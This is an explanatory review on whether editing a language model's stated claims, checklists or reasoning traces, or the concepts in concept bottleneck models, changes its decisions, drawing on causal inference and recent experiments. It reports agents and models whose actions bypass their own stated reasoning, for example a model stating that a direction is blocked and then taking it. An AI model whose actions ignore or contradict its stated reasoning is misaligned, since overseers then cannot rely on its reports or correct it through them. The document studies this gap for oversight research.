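# Does correcting a model's stated beliefs change what it does?

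## What does it mean to correct a model's stated belief?

Before they answer or act, AI models often write out intermediate claims, such as a checklist entry, a remembered fact, a step of reasoning or a note about the state of a file system. A stated belief is any such claim, and the downstream action is the answer, command or decision that should depend on it. Correcting a stated belief means replacing a wrong claim with the right one. Whether the action then changes is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of model and the kind of claim.

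Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little human supervision, has to move every unlocked log file into an archive and leave locked files alone. Its notes contain the line "beta.log is locked", but a background job has since unlocked the file, so a supervisor changes the last word to "unlocked". The agent may still leave the file where it is. The note was the only stated reason for doing so, but the agent's input also contains the whole history of the session, and its commands may have depended on that history instead. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built a task of this kind in *Computation, Not Memory* and found that editing only the lock statements rarely changed whether the agent moved a file.

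### From text to action

The agent in this example runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe how such a model works. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers, each of which alters it. The numbers produced along the way are the model's activations, and they differ from one text to the next. A separate, much larger set of numbers, the weights, determines what each layer does. Training adjusts the weights, which normally stay fixed once the model is in use. To write a passage, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

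Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer or a command. This text becomes part of the input for everything the model writes afterward, so editing it could change what the model does next. Each layer of the model moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the model can draw on the corrected text when it computes its next command. But it can also draw on the original record of events, a few hundred tokens earlier, so the command doesn't have to depend on the correction.

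### Report, representation and action

To find out what the agent "believes" about beta.log, someone could look at what the model writes about the file, what a researcher can decode from its activations, or what it does with the file. These may disagree. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured all three in a small text maze where the model gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They asked the model about its surroundings and recorded its moves. They also trained probes, which are small separate models, to estimate from its activations the agent's position and whether it held the key. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose that direction anyway.

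After the model had reasoned, probes identified the agent's exact location in only 13.1% of held-out cases, down from 34.8% before reasoning, yet the agent's moves fitted the decoded state better. This suggests that reasoning did not work simply by giving the model a more accurate representation of the maze.

Other papers find similar splits. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that prompting and persona fine-tuning can make a model speak as a historical figure while leaving its internal representation of truth largely unchanged. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) distinguishes a "report" notion of a model's state, based on what the model says about it, from a "functional" notion, based on what the model does next and how it revises. In the study's smaller models, only the report changed when the model was told a rate, and only later behaviour changed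 when it was shown a record. In larger models, the report and the behaviour moved closer together.

Decoding can also mislead, because a probe that separates true sentences from false ones may be tracking something that only correlates with truth in the test data. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that scored above 80% on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

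"Belief" here is a label for measured behaviour and representations, so using it doesn't require a view about whether models have minds. Okcu and colleagues give the same warning about their own use of the word. Philosophers require more before they apply it literally. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a state that carries information about the world is a belief only if it counts as defective when it is false. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four tests for a belief-like representation (accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use) and leave open whether any language model passes them.

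The relevant test for corrections is use, meaning that the model relies on the representation when it works out what to output. Their example is a model that has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. If pushing its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false switches the recommendation to the newspaper, that is evidence of use. They add that what a belief leads to also depends on the goal. A model trying to deceive someone also does better with true beliefs, but it acts on them quite differently. In the file example, "unlocked" is a reason to move a file only because the task is to archive unlocked files.

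### The causal picture

In a causal graph, let X be everything the model receives, including its instructions and the history of events, M its stated claim, and Y its action. An arrow runs from X to M because the model bases its claim on the history. If the action depends on the claim, another arrow runs from M to Y, and M is a mediator, an intermediate step through which the input affects the output. A third arrow runs directly from X to Y. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) treats the chain of thought as a mediator, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) draws the same graph, with a direct path and a path through the reasoning.

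We can't distinguish these paths just by watching the model. Suppose that over hundreds of sessions the agent moves the file whenever its note says "unlocked" and never when it says "locked". The history could still be producing both the note and the move, without the note causing the move. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, give the example of ice cream sales, which rise and fall with violent crime because both go up in hot weather. Closing the ice cream shops would not reduce crime.

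Conditioning on a variable means selecting the cases in which it happens to have some value, while intervening on it means setting it to that value, whatever it would otherwise have been. An intervention is written do(M = M\*), where M\* is the new value, and it deletes every arrow into M. The note now contains what the supervisor typed and no longer depends on the history. *External Validity* (2015) describes the operation as replacing the equation that normally sets the variable with a constant and leaving the rest of the system unchanged.

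Language models are unusually well suited to this kind of experiment because every fresh run begins in the same state. A researcher can give a model the same history twice, with two versions of the note, and compare the commands. Pearl (2013) notes in *Direct and Indirect Effects* that some causal quantities would require testing the same patients both with and without a treatment, which is rarely feasible.

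The same setup can be used to measure the direct path, by changing X while M is held fixed. Pearl's example is a lawsuit over whether an employer would have made the same hiring decision if the applicant had been of the other sex but had the same qualifications. Isolating the indirect path means keeping X fixed and giving M the value it would have taken under a different X. For the agent, this means keeping the file's real history and inserting the note the agent would have written if that history had been different.

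The do-operator assumes that an intervention has no side effects. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give the example of a patient who is forced to take a drug against religious objections and may not recover as a willing patient would. Editing an agent's note can also have side effects. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may treat a clash between the edited claim and the original input as an inconsistency in the prompt. If the agent then leaves the file alone, it might be because the edit looked odd, in which case the experiment would provide little evidence about how the agent uses notes it wrote itself.

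### The following rate

The quantity that most of these experiments estimate, under various names, is the following rate:

P(Y = the action that M\* implies | do(M = M\*), X = x)

It is the probability that the model takes the action implied by M\* when someone changes the claim to M\* and keeps the input the same. Over a set of cases, it is the share of edits after which the model's action matches the edited claim. The definition requires a clear implied action, but in ordinary tasks it may not be clear what M\* implies. Somov and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule turns the claim into the decision. For instance, when the claim is a marked grading rubric, the decision is a score computed from its entries.

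A following rate is easy to misread, and a toy example shows how. Let the log-odds of the right action (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the wrong one) be

a·m + b·x

Here m is +1 if the stated claim is right and −1 if it is wrong, a is the weight the model gives to the claim, and b·x is the input's direct effect on the log-odds of the right action. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance. For example, if a = 1 and b·x = −1.5, the input favors the wrong action. While the claim is wrong, the log-odds are −1 − 1.5 = −2.5, and the right action has a probability of 0.08. Correcting the claim raises the log-odds to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the probability to 0.38.

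The claim therefore has a large causal effect on what the model does, since correcting it makes the right action nearly five times as likely. But the wrong action is still the most likely one, and an overseer who only corrected the note would fail to get the right action more than half the time.

The following rate also depends on how the model chooses its output. If it samples actions according to their probabilities, the rate in this case is 0.38, of which 0.08 would have occurred without any correction. If it always takes the most likely action, as Somov and colleagues had their models do at each token, the rate is zero, even though the claim changed the probabilities. A low following rate therefore doesn't show that a claim has no effect, and attributing a high rate to the claim requires checking what the model does without the edit.

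The same correction gives very different results as the direct push varies:

| Direct push from the input (b·x) | Probability of the right action, claim wrong | Probability of the right action, claim corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| −0.5 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| −1.5 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| −3 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The correction adds 2 to the log-odds in every row, but it makes the right action the more likely one only where a is larger than the opposing push.

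In real models, influences may not simply add up. Pearl describes a patient for whom a drug works only when taken with aspirin, and a stated claim could likewise affect a model's behavior on only some inputs. So a following rate measured on one set of cases may not hold for another.

### Where to intervene, and in which direction

Researchers have intervened in four places. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of human-readable concepts and then computes its output from them, so a person can overwrite a concept's value. In a language model, the obvious target is the reasoning text, such as a note, a checklist or a chain of thought. Knowledge editing changes what a trained model treats as fact, often by altering its weights, and further training on suitable documents can have a similar effect. Researchers can also alter activations during a run, either by copying them in from another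 run (activation patching) or by adding a direction to them (steering). *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) surveys interpretability research, sorting methods by the kind of mediator they work on and weighing the advantages of each kind.

Where a researcher makes the correction affects what the experiment can establish. Editing a note changes the stated belief itself. Editing weights or activations changes something that is supposed to lie behind the stated belief, so the researcher has to check separately that the model's statements changed along with its actions. A rewritten note also affects only one session, whereas altered weights affect every later use of the model.

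Edits also differ in direction. Somov and colleagues call an edit a correction when it replaces a model's wrong claim with the right one. A counterfactual edit changes a claim the model got right so that it implies a different decision. Both kinds can test whether the model's action depends on the claim. That dependence is part of what researchers mean by faithfulness, a contested term for how well stated reasoning reflects what produced the output. Only corrections do what an overseer wants, but Somov and colleagues found that models generally followed them less often than counterfactual edits.

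The toy example suggests one way this could happen even if the model gives the claim the same weight throughout. Corrections apply only where the model went wrong, and whatever in the input misled it about the claim may also favour the wrong action. With a still at 1 and b·x at −1.5, the model follows a correction with a probability of 0.38. Suppose instead that the model got the claim right and the input mildly favours the right action, with b·x = +0.5. Falsifying the claim lowers the log-odds of the right action to −0.5, so the model follows the edit with a probability of 0.62. These numbers are invented, and the input's direct effect on the action could instead be stronger in the cases that the model gets right. However, Somov and colleagues do link the response to an edit partly to whether the input offers another way to reach the answer. The following rate measured on counterfactual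 edits is therefore a poor estimate of how often a correction would work.

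## If a person corrects a concept in a concept bottleneck model, does the prediction follow?

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, are designed so that the input affects the prediction only through a list of concepts. One network, g, predicts the concepts from an image x, c = g(x). A second function f, the head, computes the label from those concepts, y = f(c). For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might include bill shape and breast colour, and the label would be the species. If the model gets the breast colour wrong, a person can overwrite that value and run the head again.

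The prediction often follows the correction, because in the original design the head receives only the concepts, not the image. Many later versions give the head extra information alongside the concepts, and then the prediction may not change. Even in the original design, a prediction can change and still be wrong, because the list of concepts is incomplete, other concepts remain uncorrected, or the correction erased information the head was relying on.

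### Three ways to train the model

Koh and colleagues described independent, sequential and joint training. In independent training, g learns to predict concepts from images, while f learns to predict labels from the true concept values that annotators supplied. In sequential training, developers train g first and then train f on g's predictions. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

task loss + λ · concept loss

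where λ sets how much errors about concepts count relative to errors about the label.

An independently trained head learns only from true concepts, so a correction gives it the kind of input it was trained on. Without corrections, it receives g's imperfect predictions, which it was not trained on. Sequential and joint training fit the head to those predictions, including any quirks that help predict the label. In joint training, the task loss also adjusts g, which encourages it to encode extra information in the concept values.

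Developers are tempted by joint training because it can produce more accurate models. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on CUB, a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Without corrections, a jointly trained model identified the species correctly 70.8% of the time, compared with 63.9% for an independently trained one. But the paper also cites a 2021 study by Margeloiu and colleagues, which found that independent training came closest to what a concept bottleneck is supposed to do, while models trained with the other two methods tended to encode extra information about the input. The most accurate model may therefore respond less well to corrections.

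### Leakage through soft values

The models in that comparison used soft concept values, meaning probabilities or other real numbers. Suppose g usually gives "has a red breast" a value of 0.7 for one species and 0.9 for another. Both values mean yes, but the head can use the difference to tell the species apart, which is called leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that a function converts each concept's internal number into a probability, and that any intervention has to act through the internal number. A person who answers "yes" therefore has to pick one of the many numbers that mean yes, which discards whatever the original number conveyed about the species.

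Koh and colleagues set a corrected concept to the 95th percentile of the model's predictions for that concept if it is present, and to the 5th if it is absent. This keeps the value within the range the head was trained on. But every image corrected to "present" gets the same value, so the correction doesn't restore the lost information.

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with pictures of cartoon robots, which a model has to sort into two types, Glorps and Drents, by their body parts. The researchers wrote the rule that links parts to types, so they had the true value of every concept. In one version, an image–text model called CLIP labelled the concepts in the training data. When the researchers then used the true values to correct the concepts that a bottleneck model was unsure of, its accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6%, little better than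 guessing.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the soft values with the model's own answers, rounded to 0 or 1. This changed none of those answers, but accuracy dropped by a similar amount. Much of the model's accuracy had depended on the exact soft values, and any intervention, right or wrong, removed them. The researchers saw the same drop on two real datasets. But when the concepts came from the true rule, every type of model gained more from true values than from its own rounded answers.

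The direct remedy is to use hard concepts, a method Havasi and colleagues proposed in 2022. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The model uses each concept's probability to randomly draw a 0 or a 1, gives only that value to the head, and averages the predictions over several draws. The head therefore can't distinguish 0.7 from 0.9 in any single draw. This lowers accuracy. In Galliamov and colleagues' comparison, the jointly trained hard model scored 65.0% on CUB, against 70.8% for the soft one. Hard models did well once most of the concepts were corrected, but they improved slowly over the first few corrections, which are the ones a busy person is likely to make.

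Galliamov and colleagues propose a penalty during training instead. Mutual information, written I(A;B), measures how much knowing A tells you about B. With Z standing for the network's internal features, their training aims to maximise

I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) − β · I(X;C)

The first two terms reward concepts that are well supported by the features and useful for predicting the label. The last penalises concepts for carrying information about the image, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For soft joint models on CUB, the penalty cut one standard leakage score from 4.69 to about 2.0 and raised average accuracy over a series of corrections from 54.4% to 65.6%. Without the penalty, that average was well below the 70.8% that this type of model scored with no corrections. This suggests that many partial corrections did harm, and the unpenalised model's accuracy did dip midway through the series.

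The result is more convincing than the explanation. In some comparisons, the concepts in plain models contained less information about the image than those in penalised models, which should not happen if the penalty worked simply by removing that information. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that plain models discard useful information along with the rest, but the finding still means that the amount of information in the concepts is a poor guide to how a model will respond to correction.

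### Side channels

Hard values and penalties don't help if the list of concepts leaves out something the label depends on. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) cut the 85 concepts in AwA2, a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal, to nine. A linear head given the true values of all nine identified the animal in 76.2% of photographs, so correcting concepts could not raise the accuracy of a model with such a head above that. An ordinary network with no bottleneck scored 92.5%.

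Designers close this gap by adding a side channel, a set of extra variables with no assigned meaning that go to the head along with the concepts. Concept embedding models also make room for other information, by replacing each concept's single number with a long vector. Both approaches got back to about 92% on the nine-concept task. But both also restore the direct path from input to output, so the model may not need its concepts to make a prediction.

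Marcou and colleagues measured the effect on a version of CUB with 22 of the usual 112 concepts. With 20 extra variables, correcting concepts still improved the predictions. With 500, accuracy barely changed however many concepts they corrected. The concept values had improved about as much as in the other versions, so the corrections were applied correctly but the head barely used them. Among concept bottleneck models, this is the closest case to the agent that leaves a file alone after a supervisor edits its note.

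Training can largely undo this. At each step, Marcou and colleagues also replaced all the predicted concepts with true ones, updated the extra variables to match, and penalised the model if it then got the label wrong. After this intervention-aware training, the model with 500 extra variables responded strongly to corrections, much like the one with 20. With every concept corrected, the 20-variable model scored above 90%, while a linear head given only the 22 true concepts scored 84.9%, so the model's head was combining the corrected concepts with the extra variables. An older method, RandInt, works similarly, replacing a random selection of concepts with their true values during training. In both cases the model responds to corrections because it was trained to, and there is little reason to expect the same from a model without such training.

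### Testing for bypass with wrong corrections

If a model's accuracy hardly improves when a person corrects its concepts, the head may be bypassing them, or there may have been few errors to fix. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, separate these possibilities by running the intervention in both directions. In one run they replace more and more predicted concepts with true values, and in the other with deliberately wrong ones, which act as counterfactual edits. The accuracy of a model that depends on its concepts should fall as the wrong values accumulate, even if correction could hardly have improved it, whereas the accuracy of a model that bypasses them completely would not change in either run.

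Huang and colleagues compared a plain bottleneck model, a concept embedding model and their own variant, trained so that its internal filters form separate groups. On CUB, the embedding model gained less from true values than the other two, and lost less than their variant when every concept was wrong. We would expect this if some of the information behind its labels is outside the values a person can edit. Huang and colleagues argue that their variant's larger response to both true and wrong values reflects less bypassing, but they don't call it a direct measurement of leakage.

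This evidence is only moderately strong. Each curve comes from a single training run, and setting every concept wrong describes birds that don't exist, so the head may respond differently to ordinary errors. The variant also gained not quite as much from true values as the plain model did, although it started from a higher accuracy (68.7% against 65.3%) and had less room to improve.

### Missing and correlated concepts

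In the robot experiments, corrected predictions were less accurate when the concept list omitted a concept that the true rule uses. With all seven of the rule's concepts, correction raised the plain bottleneck model's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%, compared with 88% for an ordinary network. Skirzyński and colleagues then tried a list that annotators might draw up after looking at a limited sample. It replaced the general concept of foot shape with six specific types of foot, and 40% of the test robots had a type that wasn't on the list. For those robots, the true answer to all six questions is no, which gives the head no information about whether the foot is pointed or flat. With every concept corrected, the model got 77% of them right, compared with 92% of the rest.

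Three more elaborate designs can pass extra information about the image to the head, so they might have recovered the missing foot shape. None of them beat the ordinary network, and the reasons differ:

- The concept embedding model did encode the shape of unfamiliar feet, and a probe trained on those robots recovered it with 99% accuracy. But the encoding differed from the one for familiar feet, so a head trained on familiar feet couldn't use it.
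- ProbCBM, which represents concepts as probability distributions, swaps a corrected concept's image-based vector for a standard "present" or "absent" vector. Where its detector couldn't recognise a concept, these two vectors were nearly identical, so a correction removed information and added almost none.
- ECBM learns concepts and labels together from one encoding of the image. Learning the incomplete concepts made that encoding worse, and retraining without them raised accuracy by 8 points.

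Correlated concepts cause a milder problem. If the model has the colour of a bird's breast wrong, it probably has the colour of its underparts wrong too, and in a plain bottleneck model fixing one leaves the other as it was. Stochastic concept bottleneck models deal with this by learning how concepts vary together. They treat the concepts' log-odds as draws from a joint normal distribution with means μ and covariances Σ. When a person sets concept 1 to a new value η₁, the model updates its estimate for concept 2 to

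μ₂ + (Σ₂₁ / Σ₁₁) · (η₁ − μ₁)

In an invented example, two concepts each start with log-odds of −1, a probability of 27%, with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. A person confirms that concept 1 is present, which sets its log-odds to 3. The estimate for concept 2 then rises to −1 + 0.8 × 4 = 2.2, or 90%, although no one has checked it. This is risky because the update would introduce an error for a bird with an unusual combination of colours.

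Hoffmann and colleagues add this step to an existing model by training only the part that predicts covariances. This took about 740 seconds, compared with 7,200 to train the original model. They scored each model on CUB by the area under its accuracy curve as corrections accumulate, where 1 is perfect. The plain model scored 0.955 and the extended one 0.968, or 0.970 when the extended model's training included simulated interventions.

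### Which concept to correct first

Checking all 112 concepts for every photograph is a lot of work, so the order of corrections matters. A common policy is to start with the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain. Hoffmann and colleagues report that this policy takes 12 corrections on average to halve the error in the final prediction, while choosing at random takes 43. They credit these results jointly to two 2023 papers, one by Chauhan and colleagues and the other, *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Shin, Jo and colleagues, without saying which paper the figures come from. The second paper's abstract instead compares the error after the same number of corrections, and reports that an informed policy can leave less than a tenth of the error that the baseline leaves. Shin and colleagues add that the advantage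 varies a good deal with how finely one intervenes.

Hoffmann and colleagues' own results support this. For the plain model, picking the most uncertain concept gave an area of 0.955, against 0.893 for random choice. That gap is much larger than the one between the plain and extended models, so the choice of concept mattered more here than modelling correlations. But picking the most uncertain concept first leaves the model's confident mistakes until last.

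Correcting a concept also has no effect on the prediction if the head gives that concept no weight. In the robot task, the detector recognised knees no better than chance. Skirzyński and colleagues barred the head from counting knees as evidence against a type, as a designer might reasonably do, and this set the weight on knees to zero. The model became more accurate before corrections, but correcting every concept then raised its accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unconstrained model.

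A complete and correct set of concepts doesn't always settle the prediction. In another of their tests, models judged whether Sudoku boards were valid, using 27 concepts (one for each row, column and block), and deferred to a human when unsure. A board is valid only if all 27 hold. After a simulated human had verified every concept on the deferred boards, three of the four designs still deferred on 38% to 49% of those boards, because their heads had not fully learned that a single broken rule makes a board invalid.

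### Who makes the correction

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their model computes concept values for an image and for the name of each possible class, then picks the class that matches best. On ImageNet's 50,000 test images, which cover 1,000 classes, they moderately raised the value of every concept labelled as present. Accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06%. The edits fixed 41.08% of the errors and made 2.67% of the right answers wrong. On CUB, accuracy rose from 76.46% to 83.16%, with 60.67% of errors fixed and 9.92% of right answers made wrong. Stronger edits did considerably more damage.

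To test whether the meaning of the concepts mattered, Shi and colleagues shuffled which values they raised while keeping the number raised per image the same. Accuracy fell to 81.08% on ImageNet and 53.54% on CUB. This drop is good evidence that the named concepts influence the prediction in the expected way.

The experiment is weaker evidence about human correction, even though it appears under the heading "Human Intervention". The concept labels came from an automatic object detector. For the training images, the researchers had the detector look only for concepts that a language model had listed for the image's true class. If they labelled the test images the same way, they could only raise concepts associated with the right answer, and the edits would have revealed part of that answer. The shuffled control doesn't rule this out.

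A test in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026), which uses ordinary text as the bottleneck, has a similar problem. One model describes the image in captions, a filter removes class names, and a separate classifier predicts the label from the captions without seeing the image. For the 20 classes that the classifier most often got wrong, Cagliyan and colleagues added one phrase to each caption, and accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 points across three datasets (on CUB, from 41.7% to 55.5%). But they chose the phrase that best identified the true class, without checking whether the caption contained a mistake, and a person who could supply that phrase would often know the answer already.

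Most evaluations of concept bottleneck models share this weakness to some degree, because they simulate the person by copying true concept values from the dataset. Skirzyński and colleagues tried less reliable correctors as well: a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time on every concept, and a language model that looks at the image. These are the plain model's results with the seven concepts of the true rule, starting from 84.5%:

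| Concepts corrected per robot | True values | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Up to 3 | 91.8% | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| All uncertain concepts | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |

Extra corrections are harmless when they use true values. The expert, however, did best when limited to one correction, probably because later ones overwrote values that the bottleneck model had right. The language model's corrections slightly lowered accuracy, even though it, like the expert, answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. Its errors were concentrated on knees, the concept that most often needed correcting, where it did no better than chance. When the researchers swapped the two correctors' answers about knees and changed nothing else, the language model became the better corrector.

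## If a checklist or worked trace is corrected, does the model revise its decision?

Developers often have a language model fill in a checklist or similar form before it gives a verdict, so that a person can inspect the entries and correct any that are wrong. The checklist plays the role that concepts play in a concept bottleneck model. But the same model writes both the checklist and the verdict, and the original input stays in the prompt, so the verdict doesn't have to depend on the checklist.

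Somov and colleagues tested twelve open models, from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters, on four tasks of this kind. Decisions often changed after an edit, but not reliably. On fact-checking, the models' verdicts agreed with their own checklists in about 72% of cases, but agreed both before and after an edit in only about 49%.

### Tasks with one right decision per edit

In each task, a fixed rule, C, turns the intermediate structure into the decision:

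- In chemistry grading, the model marks six to eight statements about a student's answer as true or false. The grade is the number marked true.
- In fact-checking, it answers up to seven yes-or-no questions about a claim, using explanations in the prompt, and then declares the claim supported or refuted.
- In table verification, it writes a short query that tests a claim against a table, then states the result of running the query.
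- In code tracing, it lists the values of a Python function's variables line by line, then states what the function returns.

The model first writes a structure, m, and a decision, y. The researchers use the dataset to correct m if it is wrong, and make a counterfactual edit to it if it is right. They then rerun the model on the same input, with the edited structure, m\*, inserted at the start of its reply. The inserted text ends with words such as "Final grade:", so the model only has to write the new decision, y\*.

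Three measures summarise the results:

F_ID = share of cases in which y = C(m)

F_OOD = share of cases in which y\* = C(m\*)

F_Strong = share of cases in which both hold

The subscripts stand for "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution". An edited structure counts as out-of-distribution because the model did not write it. F_OOD is the rate at which the model's decision follows the edited structure, with corrections and counterfactual edits pooled.

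F_ID measures only self-consistency, so it doesn't show whether the decision depends on the structure. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, similarly found that agreement inside models is weak evidence of dependence. They compared the internal features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after reasoning, then removed the shared features to see how much the answer depended on them. When the overlap was high, removing the shared features was only 8% more likely than average to have a large effect.

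In one grading example, a chemistry question gives the energies needed to remove the third, fourth and fifth electrons from silicon (3,231, 4,356 and 16,091 kJ/mol) and asks why they rise and why the last is so much larger. Qwen-3 8B marks seven of the eight statements true, which matches the dataset, and gives a grade of 7. The researchers then change one statement, "correctly explains relationship of potential energy to ionization energy", from true to false. Six are now marked true, and the model gives a 6. This case counts towards all three measures. It would have counted only towards F_ID if the model had stayed at 7.

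### How often the decision followed

The four Qwen models below show how much the results depend on the task. Each cell gives F_ID, then F_OOD.

| Model | Grading | Fact-checking | Table verification | Code tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 0.44, 0.26 | 0.77, 0.73 | 0.11, 0.35 | 0.26, 0.26 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.92, 0.74 | 0.84, 0.78 | 0.29, 0.59 | 0.48, 0.22 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.63, 0.71 | 0.72, 0.41 | 0.28, 0.49 | 0.55, 0.35 |
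| Qwen3-235B | 0.83, 0.83 | 0.45, 0.12 | 0.66, 0.77 | 0.74, 0.16 |

In the grading task, the largest model's decisions matched edited checklists as often as they matched its own. In the code-tracing task, its decisions matched its own traces 74% of the time, but matched edited traces 16% of the time.

The pattern reverses in table verification, where all four models agree more often with an edited query than with their own. Their own queries may have contained errors that kept them from running properly. Another possible reason is that the answer is either true or false, so a model that guessed would match an edited query about half the time. Guessing would rarely produce the right grade on a scale from 0 to 8, so a rate of 0.5 isn't comparable between the two tasks.

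The fact-checking results need more caution than the others. The headline means of 0.72 and 0.49 match an average over eleven models that excludes Qwen3-235B. With all twelve models, the means are 0.70 and 0.46. A version of the paper with eight models and three tasks reports 0.74 and 0.27, a much larger gap. Fact-checking also has only 178 items, while grading and table verification have more than 1,200 each.

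Some low scores probably reflect badly formatted output. Llama-3.2 3B scored zero on table verification for accuracy, for agreement with its own queries and for agreement with edited ones. Those scores would be very unlikely on true-or-false questions if the scoring program could read the model's answers.

### When the input offers a direct solution

In the paper's code-tracing example, the trace ends with y = 4 and the function returns twice y, so the answer is 8. The researchers change the final value of y to 7, so the model only has to double 7 to follow the edit and answer 14. But the prompt still contains the function and its input, and a model that is good at running code can compute 8 from those without using the trace.

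A larger model can follow edits less because greater ability can increase b·x, the direct push from the input in the first section's toy formula, a·m + b·x, even if the weight on the stated claim stays the same. Qwen3-235B was the most accurate of the twelve models on code, at 71%, and Somov and colleagues interpret its low following rate as a sign that it actively bypasses the trace. The edited trace also misdescribes the function, so 8 is the right answer to the original question. Whether an overseer should want the model to say 14 is a separate question.

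Grading is much harder to do without a checklist. Models working without one gave the exact grade only 27% of the time on average, and a grade that counts rubric items is hard to get right without going through them. On fact-checking, models did better without the checklist. Among the eleven models tested both ways, accuracy averaged 82% without a checklist and 61% with one, so a verdict that takes little account of the checklist would often be more accurate.

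### Why corrections might fail more often

Somov and colleagues found that models tended to follow counterfactual edits more often than corrections, most consistently on grading. The two rates were closest on fact-checking, and the results for table verification varied widely. Falcon models followed counterfactual edits more often on every task in this comparison, while the direction of the difference varied among Llama models.

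This result seems backwards at first, because a correction should be easier to follow than a counterfactual edit. A correction agrees with the input, so a model that read the input well would reach the corrected decision whether it relied on the input or on the corrected checklist or trace. After a counterfactual edit, relying on the input would lead the model away from the edited decision, because the edit contradicts the input.

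The most likely explanation is the selection effect from the toy example. Corrections apply only to items where the model went wrong, and the input in those items may also push it towards the wrong decision. Those items are probably also harder, with longer checklists or more complicated queries. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same difficulty in mathematical reasoning. The model it studied solved 27.8% of problems on average, but when it retried 1,068 problems it had just failed, it solved only 18.5% with a diagnosis of its error and 15.1% without one. The comparison is loose, since that model had to redo the reasoning itself, whereas Somov and colleagues supplied a complete and correct structure.

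The two kinds of edit can also differ in size. In the silicon example, the counterfactual edit flips one entry and lowers the grade by one point. In the paper's example of a correction, which uses a weaker answer to the same question, the researchers change two entries and the model's grade falls from 6 to 2, as the corrected checklist implies. If larger changes are harder to follow, this difference in size would lower the rate for corrections. A fair test would match the two sets of items on difficulty and size of change.

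That second example also shows a weakness in F_Strong. The model's original checklist, as printed, has four true entries, but the model gave a 6, and the paper treats the two as consistent. Under a strict count, the case fails F_ID and therefore F_Strong, even though the correction worked perfectly. F_OOD is a better measure of whether corrections work, provided it is calculated for corrections alone.

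Corrections can also do far more good than harm. *Answer Engineering* (2026) describes a system that edits a model's clinical reasoning as the model writes it, using rules based on a treatment protocol. In cases of sudden hearing loss, the edits fixed 610 answers and spoiled 26, a net gain of 58.4 percentage points. On a contrasting task, they fixed 200 and spoiled 10. Because the rules aim to produce the right treatment, the spoiled answers are accidents and don't show how easily a deliberate error would spread. Some edits repaired the reasoning without changing the recommendation, and the model still put referral first instead of explicitly recommending steroids.

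### Passing the structure to a tool

Somov and colleagues conclude that the gap between F_ID and F_Strong is "largely computational". On this view, models do take account of the edited structure but have trouble applying the rule to it, for instance when they add up a long rubric. Some of the results fit this view. Qwen-3 1.7B's grade matched its own checklist only 44% of the time before any edit, so an overseer's change can't have caused those mismatches.

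The main evidence comes from an experiment with eight of the models. The model had to pass its structure to an external tool instead of stating the decision itself. The tool applied the rule exactly, and its output counted as the model's decision. For a checklist, the model had to write out the entries as a list of true and false values, and for table verification it had to copy the query.

Most gaps fell below 0.03, and none on fact-checking was above 0.03. The largest starting gap in this experiment was 0.63, but the twelve-model results imply a gap of 0.41 (0.72 − 0.31) for the same model. On grading, two small models still had gaps of 0.26 (Gemma-2 2B) and 0.18 (Falcon-3 3B), apparently because they struggled to write a valid tool call.

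The tool removes the need to calculate, but it also removes the step at which the model could bypass the structure. Once the tool decides, the input can affect the verdict only if the model miscopies the entries, so the experiment mainly measures copying. We would expect the gap to close whether the original problem was poor arithmetic or a direct route from input to verdict, so we can't infer the cause from its closing.

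A better test would hide the original input and ask the model for a decision from the edited structure alone. If the model then decided correctly, but got it wrong again when the input was restored, the rule could not have been too difficult for it. The code-tracing results already suggest this, since a model that can run whole functions should be able to double a number.

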